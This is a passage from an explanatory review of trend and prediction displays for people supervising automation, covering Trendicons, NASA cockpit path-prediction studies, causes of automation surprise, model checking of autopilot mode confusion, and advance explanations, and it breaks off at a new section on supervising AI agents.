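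the trend is worsening if (value − normal) × rate of change > 0

If every variable that meets this condition has a bold outline, an operator can search a screen of 100 symbols for the bold ones and skip the rest.

The rule needs a correct value for "normal", and it doesn't account for regular cycles. The tank that normally rises and falls once an hour spends 30 minutes of each hour moving away from its average level. Its outline would be bold for that time with nothing wrong, unless the designer allowed a margin around the normal level. The symbol is quicker to read than a graph because it leaves out the history, but operators sometimes need that history. A graph of the last three hours would show the tank's cycle.

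Smallman and Cook's 2013 paper reports no controlled test of Trendicons, and the experiments it cites concern their earlier military displays. The US Office of Naval Research and Emerson Process Management, a maker of plant control systems, sponsored the work. The paper also describes the Trendicon as "patent pending", so it is best read as a reasoned argument from people with a stake in the design.

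### A board for whole missions

Smallman and Cook sketched a "Contextualized Trend Board" for the military, with one row for each mission. Each row gives the mission's name, type and schedule, its risk and importance, its main performance indicators, relevant context such as the weather, and the available courses of action. The indicators summarise many vehicle and sensor readings, because someone supervising several missions needs to know whether each one is meeting its objectives more than how much fuel one drone has left. Unlike the plant version, the board also projects the indicators ahead.

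In the paper's illustration, a large red bar marks the risk to a communications mission. The mission's resilience is declining, and a red mark beside its symbol shows that the computer predicts it will become critical. Another column shows that the weather is affecting the mission, which gives the supervisor a possible explanation without opening another screen.

Summaries of this kind can hide serious problems. If nine vehicles are at 100% of their planned performance and the tenth has dropped to 20%, the average is still 92%. But if the tenth carries the only working radio relay, the mission may already have failed. Designers must therefore choose how to combine the variables as well as which ones to include, and a bad formula is harder to spot than a missing gauge. Smallman and Cook presented the board as an early prototype that they were still refining with military specialists.

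### Trends in the cockpit

Airliners already have several displays of this kind. The moving map shows the trajectory and the plan together, and many maps add an arc where the aircraft will reach its selected altitude if it keeps its current rate of climb or descent.

The arc could have helped in the invented climb to 30,000 feet, when the mode change slowed the climb from 2,000 to 800 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 420 knots, the aircraft covers seven nautical miles a minute. With 4,000 feet left to climb, the arc would have moved from 14 miles ahead to 35, while the mode label changed by a few letters. A pilot could have seen from the arc that the aircraft would reach its altitude much later than planned, even without knowing why the mode had changed.

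Some newer airliners also have a vertical profile display, the side view that Woods and Sarter thought pilots needed. It typically shows the aircraft, the terrain ahead and the selected altitude, and some versions include the programmed vertical path. If the crew that cruised at 29,000 feet with 31,000 in the flight computer had had one of those versions, it would have shown the aircraft below the programmed path for the whole cruise. They might still have missed the gap, because 2,000 feet is only three millimetres on a display six centimetres tall that covers 40,000 feet. A designer would have to enlarge the scale around the aircraft or mark the disagreement in some other way.

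The speed trend arrow from flight 1951 shows less than either of these, because it projects the airspeed but doesn't show whether the automation is about to add thrust.

### Design rules and their conflicts

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists 14 general rules for designing displays and automation, several of which concern trends. One is to show data together with past values, future expectations and related information. Past values show the direction and speed of change, and expectations let people check whether events are following the projection. Related information can show that an alarm is irrelevant. For example, a marathon runner's normal resting heart rate may be low enough to set off a hospital alarm all night.

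Other rules concern the automation itself. A display should show the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which it will change, and it should let people predict what the automation will do next. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people will otherwise tend to be surprised, react late and perhaps have no time to recover. They explicitly connect prediction with automation surprise, which Smallman and Cook do not. However, they mainly mean predicting the automation's behaviour, and a trend in airspeed or tank level provides only part of the information needed for that.

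They also recommend that technology interrupt people as little as the situation allows. They rank displays from those that only show information, through those that highlight or recommend, to those that stop the user's work or take control. It is hard to choose among these for a trend that nobody is looking at, because a pilot reading a checklist may not notice a bold outline, but a spoken warning about every worsening trend would disrupt the checklist and would often be wrong.

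Some of the rules don't fit the Trendicon well. Jalaeian and colleagues want a display to organise data without reducing them, and to show the overall picture and the details at the same time. A Trendicon reduces a whole graph to a symbol and puts the details one step away. Jalaeian and colleagues also consider icons better suited to simple, predictable situations and graphs to complex, uncertain ones. But Smallman and Cook designed Trendicons for refineries, which are complex, because they thought operators couldn't take in so many graphs. Both positions are plausible, and which is right may depend on the number of variables and how quickly the operator has to act.

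The 14 rules come from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from practitioners. In the first round, eight practitioners used a draft to evaluate five designs. In the second, 13 others each used a revised version to rate two technologies, and commented on the wording. This procedure can test whether designers understand the rules and can apply them, but not whether a display that follows them helps anyone notice trouble sooner. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation in practice.

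## Do trend and prediction displays help in experiments?

Researchers have tested several trend and prediction displays with students, airline pilots and nuclear operators. Such a display could help a supervisor notice a deviation sooner, predict what the automation will do next, or recover after something goes wrong. A display that helps with one of these may not help with the others. A pilot may notice a falling airspeed early without realising that it is about to make the autopilot change mode, or may know both and still handle the aircraft badly.

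### Noticing a departure sooner

The Trendicon's developers tested the symbol, which marks a worsening trend with a bold outline, against plain numbers and ordinary trend graphs. Participants used all three formats to watch for developing problems among 4, 12 or 24 indicators. They caught most problems before the variable reached a critical value when using Trendicons, but mostly afterwards when using numbers or graphs. The developers estimated that people could watch nearly five times as many indicators with Trendicons as with the other formats and still catch problems in time.

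The poor result for graphs is a problem for the simplest case for trends, because every graph showed how its variable was moving. But viewers had no quick way to find the worrying graphs. A rising line can mean either trouble or recovery, so they had to check the graphs one by one. If each check takes a second, a screen of 24 graphs takes 24 seconds, whereas a bold outline among thin ones stands out almost at once.

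In another experiment by the same group, 24 students played the supervisor of a team of robot vacuum cleaners. Each screen showed the energy use of 24 robots, frozen at one moment. Normal energy use was 50, and a robot was in trouble at 95 or above, or at 5 or below. Three, six or nine robots were heading for one of those limits. The students had to pick the robot closest to a limit, pick the one that would reach a limit first, and rank the next three that would reach one. They were more accurate with Trendicons than with plain graphs on all three tasks, and faster at ranking.

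The developers also tested an improved graph. It had fainter lines for older readings, a bar for the current distance from normal, and a mark that grew darker the sooner a straight line through the last ten readings would reach the limit. Students were faster and more accurate with it than with the plain graph. They also did better with it than with the original Trendicons when choosing the second and third robots in the ranking. Whether a display uses a symbol or a graph therefore probably matters less than whether the computer has already worked out which trends are getting worse.

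The experiment may exaggerate how much this helps. The experimenters found the correct answers to the forecasting tasks by fitting a straight line to each robot's readings, and the computer used nearly the same method to shade the mark, so the improved graph came close to giving students the answers. Its advantage over the plain graph was smallest when students picked the robot currently closest to a limit, which required no forecast. The format accounted for about 4% of the variation in results on that task, compared with at least 11% on the others.

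Real variables also level off, cycle and accelerate, so a straight-line forecast will sometimes mislead. Because every screen contained at least three developing problems, the students never had to search through hours of normal readings or decide whether an alarm was false.

A smaller change to the graphs may help too. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011) added an explicit rate of change, shown as a number or a line, to the trend graphs of a simulated process in *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*. Undergraduates performed better with it, and the line helped more than the number. The slopes of the graphs already showed the rate of change, so the students benefited from not having to work it out.

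The naval experiments that preceded the Trendicon support the same conclusion. According to Smallman and Cook's summary, participants who had to report changes in an airspace after an interruption did best when the computer picked out the changes and worst with an instant replay. A replay contains the whole trajectory of every aircraft, so lack of information can't explain why they did worst with it.

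A likely explanation is that watching a replay takes time. After a two-minute interruption, a replay at four times normal speed lasts 30 seconds. The viewer still has to spot the changes in it while the live situation moves on. Smallman and Cook's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so it's hard to judge how much the computer helped.

### Feeling the automation's commands

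In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) gave supervisors information about the controls through their hands. An operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target, and switched targets from time to time. On a separate screen, a supervisor saw the same cursor and three moving targets, and had to identify the one the operator was following. This is a simple version of the question "What is it doing now?", because the supervisor had to infer a goal from behaviour.

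The joystick set the cursor's speed, so its position was in effect the cursor's trend. In theory, that helps a supervisor work out where the operator is aiming. If the operator makes the speed proportional to the distance still to go, then

estimated target = cursor position + cursor speed / gain

The gain is how strongly the operator responds to a given distance. Gilbert and colleagues used a gain of 4.3 per second in a simulation. At that gain, a cursor at 10 centimetres moving at 8.6 centimetres a second implies a target at about 12 centimetres. In the simulation, estimating the target's position this way had a typical error about 30% smaller than assuming that the target was where the cursor was.

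Ten participants then did the task with no access to the joystick's movements, while watching a second joystick that moved with the operator's, and with a hand resting on that joystick:

| Access to the operator's commands | Share of time with the correct target selected | Average delay after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Watching the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
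| Feeling the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference Gilbert and colleagues report is that participants were more accurate when they felt the joystick than when they watched it. This difference amounts to about 1.5 seconds of correct answers in a 90-second trial. Feeling the joystick was not significantly better than having no access to it, which is the more important comparison for a designer deciding whether to add such a device. Participants said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting, so they got little from the same information when it competed for their visual attention.

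Even these small differences are hard to interpret. Participants had practised the task while feeling the joystick but not while watching it. The operator was also a person standing in for automation, and followed the target less accurately when the two joysticks were connected. This may have lowered participants' scores in both conditions with connected joysticks, since their performance depended strongly on the operator's. Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the operator with a motor, which would remove that problem.

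### Predicting what the automation will do

The most realistic tests of prediction come from NASA's Langley Research Center, where airline crews flew a full-motion simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 787. In *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested a green line on the moving map and the vertical display. The line showed where the aircraft would go in the next five minutes if the pilots did nothing more, and circles on it marked upcoming mode changes. The prediction accounted for the wind, the aircraft's performance and the autopilot's rules. The display comes close to the future-oriented feedback that Woods and Sarter had asked for.

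The clearest result comes from a descent in which the aircraft had to cross a waypoint at 11,000 feet and air traffic control told the crews to slow down early. An airliner descends slowly while it is losing speed and more steeply afterwards. Suppose the waypoint is five minutes away and the crossing altitude is 8,000 feet below. The aircraft descends at 400 feet a minute for the first minute, while it slows, and at 1,900 feet a minute for the other four, which adds up to exactly 8,000 feet. But a straight-line projection made during the first minute shows it losing only 2,000 feet and crossing the waypoint 6,000 feet too high.

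The standard vertical display draws a line of that kind from the aircraft's current flight path. Without the green line, all the pilots extended the speed brakes, panels that add drag, until the aircraft was back on its planned path. With it, pilots could see that the aircraft would meet the restriction without speed brakes, and leaving them alone saved about 500 pounds of fuel. The standard display showed the current trend accurately, but pilots who relied on it acted on a problem that was about to resolve without them.

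Etherington and colleagues tested only ten crews. The pilots' training included a video of the same arrival with the same instruction to slow down, and they then saw it again in a practice flight. The result shows that pilots can use the green line in a situation they have rehearsed, but not that the line would help them with a mode change they had never seen.

The green line also helped least when the pilots were busy. Etherington and colleagues report that many pilots quickly forgot about it when their workload rose and went back to using speed brakes. They expect more training and daily use to fix this, which is possible. But pilots are also most likely to miss a mode label when they are busy, such as during a late runway change, so a display that works mainly in quiet periods won't help with many of the surprises that matter.

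Evans, Young and colleagues' *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies* describes an earlier experiment at Langley with 11 crews and more than 220 simulated flights. The experiment included a similar path prediction and a separate system that warned crews when the aircraft was going to be, for example, too high and too fast on the approach. One scenario closely copied Turkish Airlines flight 1951, including the false radio altimeter reading and the autothrottle that kept returning the thrust levers to idle.

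That scenario could have been a direct test of whether prediction helps a crew notice the falling airspeed. However, Evans and colleagues analysed only the questionnaires that pilots filled in after each flight, so their results don't show who noticed sooner or recovered better. To compare displays, they used cases in which the same crew flew the same scenario with and without the new system. There were 18 such pairs for the path prediction and 14 for the alerts:

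| Rating compared with the standard displays | Path prediction | Predictive alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, pilot flying | Modestly lower | Higher |
| Workload, pilot monitoring | Very slightly lower | Lower |
| Situation awareness, pilot flying | Higher | Lower |
| Situation awareness, pilot monitoring | Higher | Higher |
| Usability grade, both pilots | A− | C |

On average, the pilots found the alerts acceptable but rated them lower than the path prediction. In their comments, they mentioned failures, erroneous indications, and symbols so small they were hard to notice. Evans and colleagues point out that the alerts were at an early stage of development and that crews had no well-defined procedure for using them. Better software might well change the result. The ratings and comments suggest that an unreliable prediction can add to the work of the person flying.

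The ratings of situation awareness need careful reading. Evans and colleagues used a scale on which pilots score three things from 0 to 100, combined as

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

If a display adds ten points to the demand and changes nothing else, the score falls by ten, even though the pilot understands the situation just as well. The lower score for the pilot flying may therefore reflect the effort of dealing with the alerts, which the workload rating already measured. The scale also depends on the pilot's rating of his own understanding, and a pilot who misunderstands the automation may rate his understanding highly.

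### Liking a display and benefiting from it

Pilots in Etherington and colleagues' study rated the green line's acceptability slightly above 6 out of 7, and one wrote that he would use it on every flight. But people are often poor judges of which display serves them best. In the naval experiments, both novices and experts preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of ships and aircraft, yet they identified these icons more slowly and less accurately than plainer symbols.

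Smallman and Cook call the underlying mistake "Naïve Realism". In their view, people overestimate how much they take in from a lifelike picture and therefore prefer displays that resemble the world, even when a simplified one would work better. The same mistake could explain why naval participants underestimated the value of having the computer pick out changes. Participants in the Trendicon experiment also underestimated the symbol at first.

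This matters in control rooms where operators arrange their own screens, because if they choose what looks natural, they may fill the screen with live numbers and leave out the symbols that would warn them. Choice doesn't seem to help with automation displays either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when they were shown more about it, but that letting them choose how much to see had no further benefit over a fixed setting.

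The pilots may have been right about the green line, since the speed-brake result suggests that it helped them. But their high ratings are weak evidence that it would prevent surprises, because they forgot about it under pressure.

### The missing measurements

None of these studies tested whether trend displays reduce automation surprises. Etherington and colleagues set out to address automation surprise, but they measured ratings, speed-brake use and fuel. Evans and colleagues measured workload, awareness and opinion. The students in the Trendicon experiments had no automation that could change mode unexpectedly, so their responses could vary only in timing and correctness. Sarter and Woods observed surprises in simulators, but they were studying existing cockpits, not comparing trend displays.

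In a direct experiment, researchers would arrange an unexpected mode change and give the new display to half the crews. They would record when each crew noticed the change, what it had expected, and how far the aircraft strayed before the crew regained control. Each crew could face a given surprise only once, because it would know about it after that.

Researchers have difficulty finding enough crews for these experiments. Suppose 60% of crews with ordinary displays notice the mode change late, and the new display halves that to 30%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 42 crews in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is 84 crews, or 168 pilots, compared with the 10 or 11 crews in the NASA studies. Detecting a smaller benefit would take many more. Questionnaires cost less and can provide some information from a few crews, which may be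 why researchers rely on them.

There is even less evidence on whether these displays help pilots recover. Landman and colleagues measured how well pilots recovered from an unexpected stall, but all the pilots had the same displays. In the NASA descent, the best response was to leave the aircraft alone. But an aircraft that is already 30 knots too slow requires quick and correct action, and a display that helped the crew predict the problem might not help them fix it, or might even distract them.

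### Trends compared with other information

Almost any relevant information that the old display left out may help a supervisor, so a good result for a prediction display doesn't prove that the prediction was responsible. Studies of "automation transparency" help put these results in context. In human factors, this term means showing the operator what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has.

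*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of small automatic devices throughout the plant, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems. In the other, the automation carried out whole procedures and a dedicated display represented it as an agent, and crews did not show the same benefits.

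They concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. Their experiments can't show exactly why it failed, because both the automation and the way it was displayed had changed. Perhaps an operator can learn nearly everything about a simple device from a label such as "valve closed by interlock", whereas automation that works through a procedure has many possible next steps, so transparency helped least when the automation was hardest to predict.

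A popular model of transparency for military decision aids puts prediction in its own level. The lowest level shows what the automation is trying to do, the next adds its reasons, and the highest adds the expected outcome. If predictions were especially valuable, people should gain most at the highest level. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed experiments on the model and found no consistent pattern of this kind. Performance sometimes improved from level to level, as the model predicts, but not always. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness, while another found none.

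These mixed results don't show that predictions are useless. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had interpreted the levels inconsistently and sometimes put information from one level at another. An experiment that puts reasons and predictions at the same level can't separate their effects.

Information without prediction can also make a clear difference. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes two online studies with 90 participants each. Participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars, received an AI system's opinion, and then made a final choice. Everyone saw charts of the probe's projected trajectory, but some first saw the current positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the planned entry angle.

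Srivastava and colleagues found that the extra context improved people's first and final judgments and helped them recognise when the AI was likely to be wrong. In this task, a projected trajectory was not enough by itself. Srivastava and colleagues describe their technique as a way of ordering information, but no group saw the context after the AI's advice, so the benefit may have come simply from having the context.

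The strongest ratings in Evans and colleagues' study also went to a display without a forecast, a diagram showing which flight data were valid, where they came from and which systems a failure would affect. It markedly reduced workload and greatly increased rated awareness, and pilots who were monitoring gave it an A+ for usability. These results can't be compared fairly with those for the path prediction, because crews used the diagram only in scenarios with failed data sources, and it came with shorter checklists that saved them work. Even so, a crew with a failed sensor has to know which readings to trust before any trend in them is useful. On Lion Air flight 610, for example, a trend drawn from the faulty airspeed readings could have added to the crew's confusion.

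The best tests of trends themselves compare displays that all use the same readings. In the Trendicon experiments, people with plain graphs could see the trends but still noticed most problems late, and marking the worsening trends helped them considerably. In the NASA descent, the current trend led pilots to brake when they didn't need to, and the useful display included the autopilot's next steps. A designer who can add only one thing would probably do better to have the computer find the few trends that matter than to show operators more trends.

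## Which surprises can a trend not foresee, and what else is proposed?

Some surprises happen without anything getting worse first, so even a perfect trend display would give no warning of them.

### Surprises with and without a drift

Trends are most useful when a safety margin shrinks gradually. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further while the airspeed fell. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and lost about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The wheel angle and the airspeed had both been changing before he disconnected it.

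Crews cannot foresee a sudden failure by watching trends. If an electrical fault cuts off data the autopilot needs, the autopilot may disconnect even though every reading was normal a second earlier. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews reported to a voluntary safety database in 2012. The autopilot disconnected in 11 of them. Trippe and Mauro could trace ten of these disconnections, and equipment was the apparent source of eight.

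A wrong target is harder to detect, because the automation follows it accurately. In a typical case from the reports, air traffic control changes the route, a pilot makes a mistake when entering the change, and the aircraft later turns away from the intended course. Nothing drifts before the turn, and even afterwards a display that compares the aircraft's position with the programmed route shows no error, because the mistake is in the route. Somebody has to compare the flight path with the controller's instruction. Controllers do this themselves, which may be why they spotted 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did. The Dutch pilots in de Boer and Dekker's survey credited controllers with none of their discoveries. The difference may arise partly because pilots have more reason to file a report when a controller has already seen the deviation.

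A faulty sensor can mislead both the automation and the supervisor. Suppose a tank's level sensor sticks at 60% while the controller has a target of 62%. The controller keeps the inlet open, the display shows a flat line, and the tank overflows. A trend in an independent measurement could still reveal the problem. Flow meters could do this for the tank, as the airspeed could have on flight 1951.

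The last kind of surprise follows a mode change triggered by a discrete event. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes one from a NASA simulator study. An MD-88 airliner was climbing to 5,000 feet. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain set a faster climb, which cancelled the level-off. He noticed as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500. The trend in height did not reveal the mistake, because the aircraft was climbing both before and after it, as the crew wanted.

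Watching trends may still help crews notice such surprises sooner, even if it can't predict them. In 64% of Trippe and Mauro's reports, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. But Trippe and Mauro didn't record whether a drift came before each surprise, so we can't tell from their figures how many a trend could have predicted. Pilots' actions led to 66% of the 213 surprises whose origin the researchers could establish, which suggests wrong entries and selections make up a large share.

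### Wrong beliefs and missing information

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro divides surprises by their cause. His project at Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon, distinguishes surprises caused by a wrong understanding of how the automation works (inadequate mental models) from those caused by inadequate information about its current state. He argues that no single remedy can deal with both.

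The MD-88 case shows why. A clearer mode label does little for a pilot who doesn't know that changing the climb rate cancels the level-off. But a pilot who knows the rule and hasn't noticed that the level-off has begun needs the label rather than more training.

To find out how well pilots understand their automation, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation had surprised a crew. Each pilot received three of five events, and 178 questionnaires were complete enough to use:

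| Event | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | 83% |
| The aircraft ignores a new altitude and keeps climbing | 49% |
| The aircraft doesn't turn just after take-off | 48% |
| The aircraft doesn't join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| The aircraft misses the height limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

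The easiest event has an equivalent in manual flying, where a pilot who turns too late also overshoots the beam. The two hardest depend on calculations inside the flight computer. Flying experience and the source of a pilot's automation training didn't predict the results. Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft the pilots currently flew, so the low scores don't necessarily mean the pilots misunderstood their own cockpits.

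Mauro and colleagues want training to cover four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, where its targets come from, and what it does when it reaches a target or fails to. They didn't test this training. It would also depend on accurate manuals, which the crew of flight 1951 didn't have.

A prediction like NASA's green line applies the autopilot's rules for the pilot, so it can help someone who misunderstands those rules as well as someone who has missed a mode change. The claim that no single remedy can serve both causes is therefore a little too strong. Trippe and Mauro recommend predictive displays as one of several measures, which also include simpler arrival and approach procedures from air traffic control. In 73 of the 140 cases that began with a pilot's action, the pilot was trying to follow a controller's instructions, so fewer late changes would mean fewer chances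 to make a mistake.

### Somebody still has to look

Even a predictive display helps only someone who looks at it, and Bainbridge's doubts about people as monitors still apply. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) gave people a practical monitoring task and found that diligence, distraction and daydreaming all led to failures. According to *Mission Impossible?*, a UC Santa Barbara news article about the study, people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, however carefully an employer selects and trains them. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible. That is a good reason not to design a system that needs it, but designers can't use the argument to estimate how often an ordinary supervisor will miss a trend.

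People may also keep relying on automation after it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of automation-induced complacency, describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots went on using the automation throughout its failure.

Automatic trend alerts can direct a supervisor's attention, but they also produce false alarms, which make real alarms harder to notice. OGHFA's *Attention and Vigilance*, an aviation briefing note, reports that people detect fewer critical signals as the number of non-critical ones rises.

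Alerts can also make supervision worse if supervisors come to depend on them. Suppose supervisors notice 70% of surprises in time on their own, and half of all surprises begin with a drift. If a new alert catches 95% of the drifts and supervisors keep checking as before, the share noticed in time rises to 84%. But if they relax and notice only 35% of the surprises it misses, the share falls to 66%, slightly worse than with no alert. The alert would still help with drifts, but supervisors would miss more of the surprises it can't detect.

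### Finding mode confusion before the first flight

A designer can avoid some of these demands on attention by removing the surprise from the automation. Rushby looks for such surprises with model checking, in which a program tries every sequence of events in a simplified description of a system. He describes the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it separately, then has the program search for any sequence after which the autopilot's state differs from what the pilot would expect.

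For the MD-88, the pilot's model is simple. Once the pilot arms "altitude capture", the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude unless the pilot disarms it. The actual rule is

the aircraft will level off if (capture is armed) or (the mode is "levelling off")

This would match the pilot's model if the autopilot didn't disarm capture by itself as soon as it began to level off:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
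|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture during the climb | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The program found this sequence in about a quarter of a second. Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by manually inspecting a formal description of the autopilot, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made the equivalent change, the program found a new surprise. Telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude now disarmed capture, although the pilot would expect it to stay armed. After he corrected that, the program found another surprise. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the level-off would expect to cancel it, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more correction,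 the program found no disagreement in any state the system could reach.

A repair that looks sensible can create a new surprise, which is a strong argument for the method. But the result applies only to Rushby's simplified autopilot, and he didn't know whether it matched the real one. The pilot's mental model was also a plausible guess, not a measurement of what pilots believe.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any time, and added a light that showed whether capture was armed. The pilot's actions then caused no surprises, as long as the pilot checked the light before each one. That is a lot to assume about a busy person, and Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't cover excessive demands on attention. The method also leaves out speeds and exact heights, so it can't detect a slow drift.

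Some designers would prefer fewer modes and fewer indirect mode changes. Leveson and her colleagues list about 15 design features that tend to cause mode confusion, including indirect changes. But a designer can't remove all of these features, because pilots want the aircraft to level off by itself. Mauro and colleagues doubt that anyone can simplify the automation much while it has to fly in such varied conditions. Rushby's final design is one possible compromise, in which the autopilot still changes mode by itself but the pilot's simple rule stays true.

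### Explaining an action before it happens

When automation has to do something unexpected, it can at least warn people first. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose that an autonomous system should anticipate which of its actions will surprise people and explain them in advance. For example, a firefighting drone might send its supervisor a message before it diverts to a fire that is growing faster than expected, so that the supervisor has a chance to send a different drone.

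The system needs some way to recognise a surprising action. Gervasio and colleagues list seven triggers, including a departure from what the system did before in similar situations, a change of plan, an indirect route, and a decision based on information the supervisor doesn't have. They tested such messages with four people, who looked at snapshots of a drone mission and had to work out what the drones were doing. All four found the messages useful, but the study doesn't show that supervisors were surprised less often.

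A message before the MD-88 began levelling off might have helped if it had come early enough for the captain to take it in. Advance explanations are less promising when the automation has been given a wrong target, because an aircraft that follows its programmed route hasn't changed its plan or done anything else that would set off most of the triggers for an explanation.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, developed a different kind of explanation for people who supervise autonomous ships. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" The ship's planner gives each possible route a cost for collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules, departures from the planned course and so on, and proposes the route with the lowest total. The explanation then mentions only the objective with the largest value of

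cost of the alternative − cost of the proposed route

With invented costs, the comparison might look like this:

| Objective | Proposed turn | Original route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Following the navigation rules | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeping to the planned course | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The explanation would give the collision risk, expressed as the closest distance between the two ships, and omit the drawback of leaving the planned course. The software also simulates the voyage ahead in five-second steps to find the next avoidance manoeuvre, so the supervisor gets the explanation before the ship turns.

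Four experienced officers tried the system on videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. They generally found the explanations useful, but their answers suggested that reading them added to the workload. One officer gave them little attention in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers rejected the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships, which the system couldn't do.

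Jose and colleagues warn that the novelty of the explanations may have raised the ratings. They also gave the planner perfect knowledge of the other ships' positions. With a faulty radar, the same method could produce a convincing explanation for a dangerous turn.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, gives another reason for caution. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of that choice has six parts, while a contrastive explanation, which covers only why it didn't use a colleague's card, has two. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations and trusted the system more after reading them. But he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all, and in some situations a full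 explanation was worse than none.

### Keeping the supervisor involved

Explanations also need a reader who is paying attention. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted proposals for keeping supervisors engaged into six groups, and counted how often influential studies of automation recommended each:

| Approach | Example | Share of studies |
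|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Have people either drive or not drive | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the time spent supervising | Return control to the person at intervals | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Have the person and the machine steer together | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | Award points for safe driving | About 50% |
| Support the person's understanding | Show the automation's status clearly | About 70% or more |
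| Use the context of the task | Relate information to the surrounding traffic | About 70% or more |

These figures measure popularity, not effectiveness. Researchers who specialise in supervision may be reluctant to recommend abolishing it, even though abolishing it, where possible, is the surest way to avoid its problems. One group that Cabrall and colleagues cite came close to recommending this after studying videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road. The drivers showed signs of complacency, and the researchers concluded that a person should either drive the car or have no part in controlling it.

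Some experiments support handing control back to people from time to time. In one study from 1996, people monitored the automation better after a period of manual control. In another, switching every 15 seconds worked better than switching every minute, but people had to work harder. In a driving simulator study, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed over control at fixed, predictable intervals than when it did so because they had looked away from the road.

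Carmakers have mostly relied on warning drivers who seem inattentive. In about 2017, a Tesla whose driver ignored the first message to hold the wheel went through five more stages of warning in 37 seconds, the last of which switched on the hazard lights. Such a system can detect hands off the wheel more easily than inattention, because a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

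### Matching remedies to surprises

The remedies overlap, and few of them have had a direct test against automation surprise, so the matches below rest mainly on how each one works:

| Surprise | Does a drift come first? | Most promising remedy | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of margin | Yes | Automatic trend alerts, especially on control effort | Too many false alarms |
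| Sudden failure | Usually not | Training and regular practice in taking over | A failure unlike those in training |
| Wrong target | Not until the automation acts on it | A predicted path, checked against the instruction | Nobody makes the comparison |
| Faulty shared sensor | Not in the faulty reading | Comparison with an independent measurement | No independent measurement exists |
| Mode change after a discrete event | Often not | Model checking and redesign, or a message before the change | The model omits the relevant case |
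| Sound action that looks wrong | Not necessarily | A short explanation in advance | The supervisor is too busy to read it |

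## Does the argument carry over to AI agents and language models?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, that it uses over many steps to carry out a task. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program and checks on it occasionally is doing supervisory control. The case for watching trends comes mostly from cockpits and process plants, so the first question is whether people who supervise agents have the same problem.

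### How people supervise agents

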